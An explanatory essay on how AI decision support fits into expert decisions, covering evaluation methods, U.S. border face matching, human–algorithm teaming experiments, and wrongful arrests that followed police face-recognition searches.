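# Integrating AI decision support into expert decisions in medicine, law and security

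## How recognising something differs from deciding what to do

AI decision support is software whose output a professional considers when making a decision they are responsible for. For example, a doctor gets a suggested drug, a judge gets a risk score, or an officer gets an alert. Perception tools instead report what is in an image, sound or signal, such as a face match or a suspicious spot on a scan. Both usually use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past examples. Vendors sell both as AI, but they behave quite differently in use.

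An automated passport gate is a perception tool. A camera photographs the traveller, and software scores how similar the picture is to the one stored in the passport. The gate opens if the score is above a threshold; otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* reviews the early work on systems that advise cardiologists on which drug to give for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The software has to estimate how well each drug would work in a particular patient and how toxic it would be. The cardiologist then weighs those estimates against information the software may lack, such as the patient's tendency to stop taking pills.

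### Why perception tools are easier to put into use

The claim is that tools like the gate are easier to deploy than tools like the drug adviser. Evidence from medicine gives this some support. Topol (2026) writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that interpreting medical images is AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and that randomised trials have validated it. The usual explanations for the difference involve five features, each of which a buyer can check for in any proposed system.

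One difference is ground truth, the fact against which someone can check an output. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In *A sneak peek into the book*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the progress of face recognition to developers having labels that show which pairs match, so that with enough data and computing power a model learns what distinguishes one face from another. When a doctor chooses between two drugs, the outcome is known only months later, and the record shows how the patient did on the chosen drug but not how the same patient would have done on the other. A buyer can check how long it takes to learn the right answer, and in what share of cases anyone ever learns it.

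The question should also be narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about law in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to evaluate because there are clear right answers. Preparing a court filing is harder to evaluate because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy and there is no single right answer. A simple way to test whether a question is narrow enough is to give the same cases to several experts separately and count how often they agree.

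A stable target also helps an AI system stay accurate. A face changes slowly over the life of a passport, whereas drugs, guidelines and the mix of patients in a clinic all change, and a system whose advice doctors follow will change the prescriptions in next year's data. Testing the system on cases from a later year or another site shows how much such differences affect its accuracy.

When the gate wrongly refuses a traveller, the fallback is an officer's desk, and the traveller loses a few minutes. But nobody is there to notice if the gate opens for an impostor, so the question about fallbacks needs a separate answer for each kind of error.

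Finally, the officer can act on the gate's output with almost no other knowledge, while the cardiologist has to combine the drug adviser's output with a lot of what she already knows. To do that sensibly, she has to guess which of those facts the software has already taken into account. If someone could act on a system's output without opening the rest of the file, the system is easier to integrate.

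In practice, a task can have some of these features without the others. Reading a scan is a narrow question, but a biopsy confirms the answer only for patients who are sent for one, so scan-reading is a less clear example of recognition than face-matching. None of the five features measures how capable the model is. A strong language model may give better treatment advice than the doctor would have reached alone, but the hospital still has to find out whether it does, and for which patients it doesn't.

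### Narayanan's three kinds of AI

The best-known version of this contrast comes from a 2019 talk. Narayanan, in *How to recognize AI snake oil*, sorted AI uses into three groups:

- Perception: identifying songs, recognising faces, reading scans, transcribing speech. Progress was genuine and rapid, he said, because these tasks involve no uncertainty or ambiguity about the answer.
- Automating judgment: filtering spam, grading essays, detecting hate speech. These were imperfect but improving, and some error would always remain because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision.
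- Predicting social outcomes: who will reoffend, who will do well in a job, which child is at risk. He called these "fundamentally dubious".

His main evidence on the last group was a prediction contest in which 457 researchers tried to forecast children's life outcomes using about 13,000 pieces of information per family. The best models did hardly better than a linear regression on four variables. From this and similar results he concluded that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than manual scoring with a few features, a claim he described as falsifiable. He also fairly called his division incomplete and crude. Treatment advice, for example, belongs to two of the groups because it requires both a forecast of what each drug will do and a judgment about which side effects are worth bearing. His scheme also recognised that a tool can raise ethical concerns because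 it works, as he thought face recognition did.

Narayanan and Kapoor remain strongly critical of prediction about people, a practice that they and two co-authors named "predictive optimization". *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that, as far as he knows, no vendor of hiring software has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance at all.

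For the rest of AI, Narayanan (2026) now draws the dividing line between tasks whose results someone can verify and tasks whose results nobody can. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he says AI is much better at the verifiable ones. His companion essay, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, applies this to law. A chess program improves by playing millions of games and learning immediately who won, but no process gives a model quick and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. This line seems better than his 2019 one for sorting today's tools, because language models have improved enormously at the sort of task he then classed as judgment, while checking their output remains awkward.

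In the keynote, Narayanan also separates capability from reliability. Across models from three leading companies over about two years, his team found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The difference matters a great deal to professionals. If a system with 70% accuracy gets the same 70% of tasks right every time, an organisation can deploy it on those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, Narayanan considers it pretty useless for automation.

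The strongest dissent comes from economists. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, looked at prediction tools for pretrial release, medical testing, workplace safety inspections and college course placement. For each they computed the marginal value of public funds:

MVPF = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC)

Here ΔW is what the policy is worth to the people it affects, ΔE is what the government spends on building and running the tool, and ΔC is what the government saves. When the savings exceed the spending and people still benefit, economists write the value as infinity, as was the case for all four tools. The proposed explanation is that officials regularly rank cases in the wrong order, and that software, unlike most social programmes, doesn't get worse as it spreads.

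The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Narayanan compares AI with a short scoring formula, while the economists compare it with an unaided official, so they can both be right. Narayanan acknowledged in his 2019 notes that simple formulas often predict better than experienced experts, because human predictions are noisy. The economists limit their claim to carefully built tools and call for more research and development, not immediate roll-out. They also concede that past records cannot show how decision-makers will respond to a tool. The two camps still disagree about whether a better ranking is enough to justify using it to make decisions about people, and how much of the gain remains when a judge or doctor uses the ranking to decide.

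*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor badly underrate the changes that superintelligent AI would bring. This objection is more relevant to how long professionals will keep making these decisions than to how to test a tool they use now.

### Where the AI sits in the work

The same model can help or harm depending on when its output reaches the expert. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore recommends that laboratories validate a tool for one specific use, such as triage or second reading. Most systems deliver their output at one of six points in the expert's work.

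| Position | What the system does | What its errors do |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Settles routine cases alone and sends the rest to a person | A wrong refusal costs a delay; a wrong pass goes unseen |
| Triage | Sorts cases by how much expert attention each receives | An urgent case ranked low waits, or gets a quick look |
| Second reader | Gives its reading after the expert's own, or separately from it | False disagreements cost time; a shared miss stays missed |
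| First opinion | Gives its assessment before the expert has formed one | The expert may anchor, drifting towards the first view seen |
| Alert | Shows nothing until a score crosses a threshold | Misses leave no trace; false alarms wear out attention |
| Drafter | Writes the note or brief that the expert edits and signs | A mistake sits inside fluent text, where the expert must hunt for it |

Outside the pure gate, the joint performance of the person and the system is what counts. Suppose a doctor alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, the system alone gets 90, and the doctor using the system gets 86. This is augmentation, because the doctor does better with the system than without it. It would be synergy only if the pair also beat the system alone. Researchers distinguish the two when they pool such experiments in meta-analyses.

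In this example the doctor has failed to use some of the system's correct answers. Giving a correct output too little weight is called under-reliance. Automation bias is the opposite error of accepting a wrong output, or missing something the system missed, because one relies on the system. Urging doctors to trust the system more will tend to reduce under-reliance but increase automation bias. Reducing both at once requires some way to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

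### Counting errors

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on scans from 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, so the base rate is 2%. The tool flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 90%. It correctly does not flag 931 of the 980 healthy patients, so its specificity is 95%.

Both figures sound good. But the tool has also flagged 49 healthy people, which makes 67 flags in all, and only 18 of them are right. A doctor who opens a flagged scan will find disease about 27% of the time. This last number is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the base rate. With p for the base rate,

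positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same tool, used unchanged in a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, raises 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 82% of its flags are right.

The hospital can also move the threshold. Suppose that at a higher setting the tool flags 14 of the original 20 ill patients and only 10 healthy ones. Its flags are now right 58% of the time, but four more patients go home with an undetected disease. The hospital can't tell from the scans alone whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how much harm a miss does, how much harm a false alarm does, and whether a doctor who has seen 49 false alarms still looks properly at the next flag.

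### Five kinds of test

The easiest way for developers to test a finished model is to run it on old records and measure how often its output matches what turned out to be true. A stricter version uses records from other hospitals or later years. Developers can learn much of what they need to know about a passport gate this way, because the gate acts on its own output. They learn less about a system that advises on drugs, because a doctor decides whether to follow the advice and the records don't show how patients would have responded to drugs they weren't given.

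The next step is a study in which experts assess stored cases, which medicine calls a reader study. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* argues that such a study should usually compare clinicians with AI against clinicians without it. It also says that a report should give the number and experience of the readers, how the researchers chose the cases, and the length of the washout period, which is the gap that lets readers forget a case before seeing it again. Results from small reader studies can look stronger than they are. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes one in which three pathologists looked for cancer in 167 lymph-node slides. Their average sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2% with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

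Silent running means operating the system in the real workplace with its output hidden. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that processed live X-rays in Britain's National Health Service without showing the results to radiologists or other clinicians. The method is safe because nobody can over-rely on output they never see, and it catches faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* reports a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its score on a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The team traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. Changes in patients and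 image format can evidently make a perception tool fail too.

Only a study in which people see the AI's output can show whether it changes what they do, and the most dependable kind is a randomised trial. Patients, doctors or sites are assigned the AI by chance, so a difference between the groups is hard to attribute to anything else. Good results in earlier tests don't guarantee success in a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* describes PROTEUS, a trial at twenty British centres of AI help in reading heart ultrasounds taken under stress. It aimed to show that decisions made with the AI were no worse than usual care by more than a preset margin, but overall it did not. Randomised trials are also scarce. A 2026 count cited in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* found that 2.4% of 4,667 studies of medical AI were randomised trials. *The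 Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites 19 prospective randomised trials among 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine.

The hardest evidence to get is the outcome for the person affected. A randomised trial may measure it, or may measure only an earlier step, such as whether doctors changed their prescriptions. *AI as an intervention* recommends treating the system like a drug, as something that ought to improve patients' outcomes, and working backwards from those outcomes to what the model should predict. Outside medicine, the relevant outcome can be a job, or weeks spent in jail before trial. Narayanan argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. For a system that only advises, that is a reason to measure what happens to them directly.

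## Face checks at the United States border

U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which inspects people arriving in the United States, uses face matching at airports much as a passport gate does, but with an officer at the booth. The software checks only who the traveller is. The officer then decides whether that person may enter, based on factors such as visas and past conduct.

The agency calls the airport process Simplified Arrival. As U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2025) describes it in the rule that now governs the system, and as government auditors described it three years earlier, it runs like this:

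1. The airline sends its passenger list before the flight lands. A matching service gathers the photographs that the government already holds of those passengers, from passports, visas and earlier border crossings, and turns each into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. These templates form the gallery.
2. At the booth a camera photographs the traveller, and the service compares the picture with every template in the gallery. If it finds a match, the traveller's record opens and the officer starts the interview.
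3. If it finds none, the officer scans the passport, and the software compares the live picture with the one photograph stored in the document.
4. If that comparison fails too, and the traveller is 14 or older, the officer must send them to secondary inspection, where other officers check their identity more thoroughly. A supervisor has to approve the release of anyone who arrives there with a mismatch.

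Many people fail the gallery search for routine reasons. A first-time visitor who needs no visa may have no photograph on file, a soldier may be travelling on military orders, or the airline may have sent faulty data. The passport check clears most of them while they are still in the queue.

### A small gallery and a good photograph

The passenger list makes the search much easier. Suppose the software wrongly matches two random strangers with probability f, and the gallery holds N people. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the chance that someone who isn't in the gallery matches at least one person in it is

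1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when that product is small. If f is one in a million, a gallery of 300 passengers gives a false match about once in 3,300 searches. A database of ten million faces gives about ten false matches per search. The police searches that have ended in wrongful arrests use galleries of the large kind.

The list also helps catch impostors, because someone travelling under another name has no photograph of their own in that flight's gallery. But the gallery does include the real passport holder's photograph, and an impostor will probably choose a passport whose holder looks similar. The system caught one man who was carrying his brother's valid American passport. The calculation above assumes the two people are strangers, so it is of little use for estimating how often the system would mistake one brother for another.

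The agency also controls the photograph. It uses good cameras and lighting, and software that rejects poor images. Some cameras show travellers how to pose, and others have several lenses for people of different heights. Officers can retake the picture or ask a traveller to lower a mask.

Google's eye-screening software had no such advantages in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) followed its use in eleven clinics. The software looks for damage from diabetes in photographs of the back of the eye, and it had done about as well as specialists on stored images. In the clinics, nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the software rejected about a fifth of the first 1,838 images as ungradable. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.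 The airport system rejects pictures it can't use too, but the traveller's passport is then scanned instead. In the clinics, a rejection could mean that a patient had to travel to a specialist on another day.

### How accurate the matching is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching algorithms that developers submit. In results quoted in the 2025 rule, the share of true matches that an algorithm missed ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, note that many leading algorithms now exceed 99.9% accuracy on NIST's high-quality images. Because algorithms differ this much, a single error rate for face recognition in general is not useful, and a buyer needs the figure for the particular product.

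U.S. Customs and Border Protection reports that its supplier ranks in the top five in most categories of NIST's latest test of gallery searches. The agency estimates that in operation the system correctly matches at least 98% of travellers, against a target of at least 97%, and falsely accepts 0.02%, against a target of at most 0.1%. Part of the gap between the 98% match rate and the laboratory score of 99.9% probably comes from travellers with no usable photograph on file, a problem that a laboratory test can leave out. NIST found that all the algorithms it tested improved greatly when the gallery held about six earlier pictures of each passenger, so the system should work best for frequent travellers.

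### What the inspector general counted

*CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), analysed the records of all 51.1 million travellers whom the airport system processed between May 2019 and September 2021. Officers referred about 23,000 of them to secondary inspection after a mismatch, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) identified 39 impostors.

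That is a referral rate of 0.045%, or one traveller in 2,200. The agency's later estimate would allow for 2% of travellers failing the gallery search. At that rate, about a million people would have needed the passport check, and all but about 23,000 of them would have matched their passport photos.

Of the travellers referred, about one in 590 (0.17%) was an impostor. A hospital would probably switch off an alert with a positive predictive value that low. It is tolerable here because a false alarm usually does little harm and impostors are so rare. The system found one impostor per 1.3 million travellers, so a referred traveller was about 2,200 times more likely to be an impostor than the average traveller.

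The records of the 39 cases also show that a correct match did not determine whether officers let the person in. Officers refused 22 of the impostors, admitted 15 as US citizens, and let in two more with orders to appear before an immigration judge. Prosecutors initially accepted three cases.

DHS OIG set out to check whether officers had followed the rules for mismatches, and concluded that they had. It could not detect impostors whom the software had matched, because they leave the same record as honest travellers. It also could not detect impostors whom officers had questioned at secondary inspection and released. The 39 cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity from them. All 39 fall on or after 26 September 2020, so the list is empty for almost the first 17 months. It seems unlikely that no impostor tried to enter in that time, even allowing for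 the collapse of air travel in 2020, and the audit doesn't explain the gap.

More recent totals are much larger. Identity Week's *CBP doubles down on seamless global entry* reports a 2025 speech in which an agency official said the agency had processed 803 million travellers to date, with match rates above 99%, and had caught 22,000 people using false identities. About one traveller in 36,500 was caught, some 36 times the rate in the audit. The rate is probably higher because these totals cover more than airports, though the software may also have improved. Biometric Update's *CBP built out more face biometrics capabilities during COVID doldrums of 2020* reports an earlier count of seven impostors at airports and 285 at land crossings. Gilmer, in *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use*, also quotes an official who placed the "vast majority" of catches along the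 Mexican border. Because base rates differ so much between locations, a figure for the whole programme is a poor guide to any one airport.

### Why officers can no longer overrule a mismatch

Officers at the booth used to be able to continue processing a traveller whom the software had failed to match if they judged that the faces were the same. The agency has removed that power for travellers aged 14 and over. The system now enforces a referral and alerts a supervisor when the match fails. The audit found that officers could still use their discretion for younger children, whose faces change quickly.

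The likely reason is the covert tests the agency ran between November 2018 and August 2019, in which its own testers posed as impostors at the border. According to DHS OIG, officers mostly followed the procedure but did not always spot the testers. The agency first responded with written guidance that made referral compulsory, then built the requirement into the software.

Psychologists have since run experiments relevant to this choice. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked members of the public to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Everyone judged half the pairs alone. For the other half, one group also saw an automated face matcher's answers, and the researchers truthfully told them it was right 97.6% of the time. That group's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while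 a control group's barely changed.

This is augmentation without synergy, because always copying the matcher would have produced 2.4 mistakes per 100 pairs, while the people making the final decisions made 16.5. They overruled many of the matcher's correct answers and accepted wrong ones. When the matcher wrongly matched two different people, the decision-makers' accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than it had been without help.

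The researchers then tried showing a similarity score next to the verdict and hiding the matcher's overall accuracy, but neither made a significant difference. In the last experiment, they placed the matcher's mistakes on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly unaided, so the mistakes should have been easy to catch. People using the matcher were still less accurate than the matcher alone, at 82.9% against 90.5%. But a matcher that was right only 55% of the time did not make people less accurate, so they weren't following it blindly.

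Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, changed the order by having participants answer before seeing the matcher's suggestion, then letting them revise. With a 95% accurate matcher, accuracy rose from 71% to 80% on ordinary pairs and from 58% to 65% on hard ones, still well below the matcher's own accuracy. When the matcher was made to be wrong 95% of the time, people lost only three points on ordinary pairs but fell from 54% to 38% on hard ones, and afterwards they rated the bad matcher about as useful as the good one. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the larger drop on hard pairs is worrying if human oversight is meant to be strongest in difficult cases.

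Trust explains some of the shortfall. In the 2024 experiment by Carragher and colleagues, people scored 82% alone and 91% with the help of a matcher that scored 95% on its own. Those who said beforehand that they trusted the matcher improved by a median of 10 points, compared with 6.25 points for those who didn't. People's confidence in their own ability wasn't significantly related to how well they did, which makes it hard for them to know when to defer to the matcher.

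These results may not fully apply to border officers, who have training and more at stake than the participants, most of whom were paid volunteers working online. These differences may matter less than one would hope, since a study that Carragher and Hancock cite found that passport officers were on average no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, though individual officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%.

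A bigger difference is that impostors are rare at the border, while in most experiments half the face pairs are mismatches. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cut the share of mismatches to 10% and then 5%. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people became more inclined to answer "match". Even 5% is tens of thousands of times the rate at which the airport system found impostors, and an officer could work a whole career without meeting one.

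The experiments support removing the officer's power to override a mismatch. An officer who clears a mismatch at a glance replaces the software's result with a less reliable judgment, while secondary inspection adds new evidence, such as answers to questions. The experiments are less reassuring about the opposite error, in which the software wrongly accepts an impostor. Removing the override does not address this error, and the officer at the booth, who is the main remaining safeguard, has just seen a screen reporting a match.

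### When people and algorithms combine well

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) reports a much better result from combining human and algorithm judgments. Forensic examiners, who compare faces for a living, and algorithms separately rated how likely it was that each pair of face images showed the same person. The researchers then averaged the ratings. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than either alone.

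The first of two obvious differences from the other experiments is the people. On a difficult test reported in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students scored 82%, forensic examiners 90%, and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural talent for faces, 97%. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that both expert groups had some insight into their own accuracy, so their confidence carries information that an average of ratings can use.

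The second difference is who combined the human and algorithmic answers. The examiners never saw the algorithm's answer, so it couldn't sway them, and a formula then weighed the two. In the experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, people also began with an independent answer, but they then had to do the weighing themselves, and most of the possible gain disappeared. It is hard to say which difference matters more, because these studies didn't vary the two separately. Without a formula, 40 of 94 participants in one condition of the study by Kokje and colleagues still beat the AI's accuracy when they had its help, although 30 also did so on the pairs they judged alone.

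U.S. Customs and Border Protection defends its system by arguing that people with technology at their disposal serve its mission best. In face matching, this is true when experts' ratings are averaged with the machine's, but not, on average, when a person sees the machine's verdict before deciding. A border agency could use this averaging in secondary inspection, where an examiner could record a judgment before seeing the score. European law instead requires two people to confirm some face identifications.

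### Privacy and unequal errors

The October 2025 rule, which took effect on 26 December, lets the government photograph every foreign national who enters or leaves the country. It ends the limits that had kept exit checks to pilot schemes and removes the photography exemptions for children under 14 and people over 79. Most of the 320 public comments on the 2020 proposal opposed it.

Many commenters feared surveillance or said the government would keep and share too much data. U.S. Customs and Border Protection replies that it photographs people only where they must already prove their identity, with cameras they can see, and that it takes no images from security cameras. US citizens may decline and have an officer or airline agent inspect their passport instead. If they take part, the agency deletes the new photograph within 12 hours of confirming their identity and citizenship. Foreign nationals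 can't decline, and their photographs go to a government database that retains certain records for up to 75 years.

The reply also admits that signs about the right to decline were sometimes missing. It notes allegations by some citizens that officers had sent them to secondary inspection, or that staff had said they couldn't board, because they refused a photograph. So people have a formal right to decline, but how freely they can use it depends on the airport. The reply also acknowledges that a pilot scheme suffered a cybersecurity incident in 2019.

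Commenters also worried that the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. NIST has found this in many algorithms, with false match rates differing between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. When false matches are more common in a group, an impostor from that group can get through more easily, and when missed matches are more common, more of the group's honest travelers are sent to secondary inspection.

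The agency answers that NIST detected no such difference in false matches for some of the most accurate algorithms, and that its own statistical tests show no measurable effect of age, sex or nationality on match rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agency doesn't record race. It uses citizenship as a substitute, which would miss a difference between Black and white Americans.

Some commenters asked for a minimum accuracy for every group. The agency points to its overall target of 97%, which is a weaker standard. If 95% of travellers matched at a rate of 99%, the remaining 5% could match only 59% of the time and the system would still meet the target. The agency would answer the objection better by publishing match and referral rates for each group than by citing an average.

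The agency's own estimates also don't establish whether the system is worth its cost. At a 3% discount rate, the agency expects the system to cost about $1.3 billion from 2017 to 2029 and to save about $578 million, mostly in time. Better security would have to justify the remaining $722 million, and the agency says it could not quantify that benefit. Regular covert tests with published results would at least show what share of impostors the system and its officers catch.

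## Face searches in police investigations

A detective with a still from a shop's camera often has no name to check, so she searches a database of people who mostly have nothing to do with the crime. Border control can use much the same software, but only to check a traveller's face against the one identity claimed in the passport. Even a correct match only identifies the person in the detective's picture. The search is decision support because she still has to decide whether that person committed the crime and whether she has enough evidence for an arrest.

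### Why a search can name someone when the culprit is absent

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a false match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the usual procedure. An operator submits a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image. The software compares it with every photograph in the database and lists the most similar faces, with a similarity score for each. The list can include dozens or hundreds of people. Florida's shared database holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs, and 221 agencies can search it, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

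Unless the operator sets a minimum score, some face always comes first. If the culprit isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong. Suppose he is in it with probability q, and that when he is, the software ranks him first with probability h. The chance that the top candidate is the culprit is then

q × h

If q is 60% and h is 90%, the answer is 54%, so nearly half of all top candidates are innocent. The detective's screen shows the similarity score but not q or h. A "93% match" means two templates are close on the software's own scale, not that there is a 93% chance they show the same person. A higher score is still better evidence than a lower one, but to turn a score into a probability, the detective would need to know how often strangers in a database of that size reach it.

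Even an innocent top candidate will look like the culprit, because the software searches for resemblance. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also adds lookalikes, as with the border galleries.

All the passengers on a flight could plausibly be standing at the booth, but hardly anyone in a statewide or worldwide database has any connection to the crime. Ordinary facts such as where the candidate lives therefore become important evidence. In both of the following cases, the candidate lived hundreds of miles from the crime.

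### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for her with Clearview AI, which, as Sottile (2026), in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, explains, has a database of billions of photographs copied from the internet. The search pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. Several people then had a chance to stop the error:

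1. The West Fargo investigator searched the photograph on a fake identity card. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also covered the bank's surveillance pictures. As Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out in remarks that FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* quotes, the person using a fake card isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match could have led to the wrong woman.
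2. West Fargo's detectives charged nobody, because they lacked the evidence. They told MPR News (2026) that they shared the lead with Fargo at Fargo's request. So one department did treat the match with proper caution, but its caution had no effect on the other department's case.
3. The Fargo detective appears to have compared the match with Lipps's social-media and driving-licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Comparing more photographs of her tests only the resemblance that had put her on the list. Her lawyers say that he ignored a tattoo on her neck, which the woman in the bank footage didn't have, and never looked at her financial records. The city denies that he did no further investigation.
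4. Prosecutors accepted the case, and on 1 July a judge signed a warrant that allowed her extradition from anywhere in the country. Her lawyers say the police had presented the match as a positive identification, which the city also denies.
5. US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July, and she then spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, where she says nobody interviewed her. She reached the jail in Fargo's own county on 30 October. A police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) has the department learning of this only on 5 December, although her lawyers say they have seen an email that told North Dakota officials of the arrest on the day it happened.

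On 12 December her lawyer gave the police bank records that showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. A detective interviewed her a week later, and on 23 December he, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. She left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest, having lost her home, her car and her dog. Some of her jail time in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, so the false match may not explain all of it. But the check that cleared her took eleven days, and the police could have tried to make it before asking for a warrant.

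The dismissal lets prosecutors refile the charges, and three months later Zibolski still said he wasn't certain that Lipps was uninvolved. She sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that both deny breaking the law, but that the city acknowledges its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it.

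### Jalil Richardson

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, had other evidence besides a face recognition match when they sought a warrant for Jalil Richardson, but he was the wrong man. On 2 April 2025 a man bought a car in a supermarket car park, and he learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. An officer from the sheriff's office ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Richardson as an "85% match". Richardson lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina.

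The sheriff's office described what happened next in a statement to Action News Jax's *JSO*. The buyer and the buyer's brother, who was at the sale, separately picked Richardson's photograph from a line-up. A judge found probable cause, the level of evidence US law requires for an arrest, and signed a warrant. After the arrest, a second judge held a full hearing with Richardson and his lawyer present. The buyer identified Richardson again, and that judge also found probable cause.

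Richardson's timecards proved that he was at work in North Carolina when the car was sold. He says nobody contacted him before the arrest to ask whether he had been in Florida. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his* reports that he learned of the warrant only when he called the police to his home about something else. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and about 50 more in Jacksonville, and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that his lawyer tried for months to present the evidence before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026.

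An officer could have prevented all this by calling Richardson's employer. The two judges and the prosecutors had a harder job, because the case included two eyewitnesses by the time it reached them. The sheriff's office says, correctly, that face recognition was "one tool, but certainly not the only tool". But apart from unspecified "other evidence", it cites only the witnesses' identifications, which depended on the search.

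### How the search contaminates a line-up

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among pictures of "fillers", people who look similar to him and whom they know to be innocent. If a tip or a fingerprint led police to an innocent suspect, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit, which is why a witness picking out the suspect counts as evidence of guilt. A face search removes that protection because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit, while the fillers are chosen for looking like the suspect. Even if he is innocent, he will usually be the closest match to the face the witness remembers, and an honest witness may well choose him.

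We can measure how strongly an identification points to guilt by dividing the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect by the chance that they pick an innocent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that witnesses pick guilty suspects 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time, an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. If they pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An identification by a second witness multiplies the odds by another 1.5 at most, and probably by less, since a lookalike who fooled one witness is more likely to fool the other.

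Richardson's case fits this explanation. According to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), the two witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller, so a brief glimpse can't explain their mistake. The buyer had also seen Richardson's photograph in the line-up before identifying him at the hearing.

In Dillon's case, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The restaurant's manager, who had described the man as a regular customer, viewed a line-up and wrote that she was "100%" sure it was Dillon. He lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never visited the town. The ACLU says that witnesses picked the person the software had wrongly matched from a line-up in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests after face searches then known in the United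 States.

### Scanning a crowd for people on a list

Police also use face recognition to look for people they can already name. In a live deployment, cameras compare passers-by with a watch-list, and the system raises an alert only if a similarity score exceeds a threshold. An officer can then approach the person and ask for identification. This is much closer to the passport gate, because the officer only has to check whether this is the person on the watch-list and can usually find out within minutes. If the alert is right, police already have a reason to want that person, such as an outstanding warrant.

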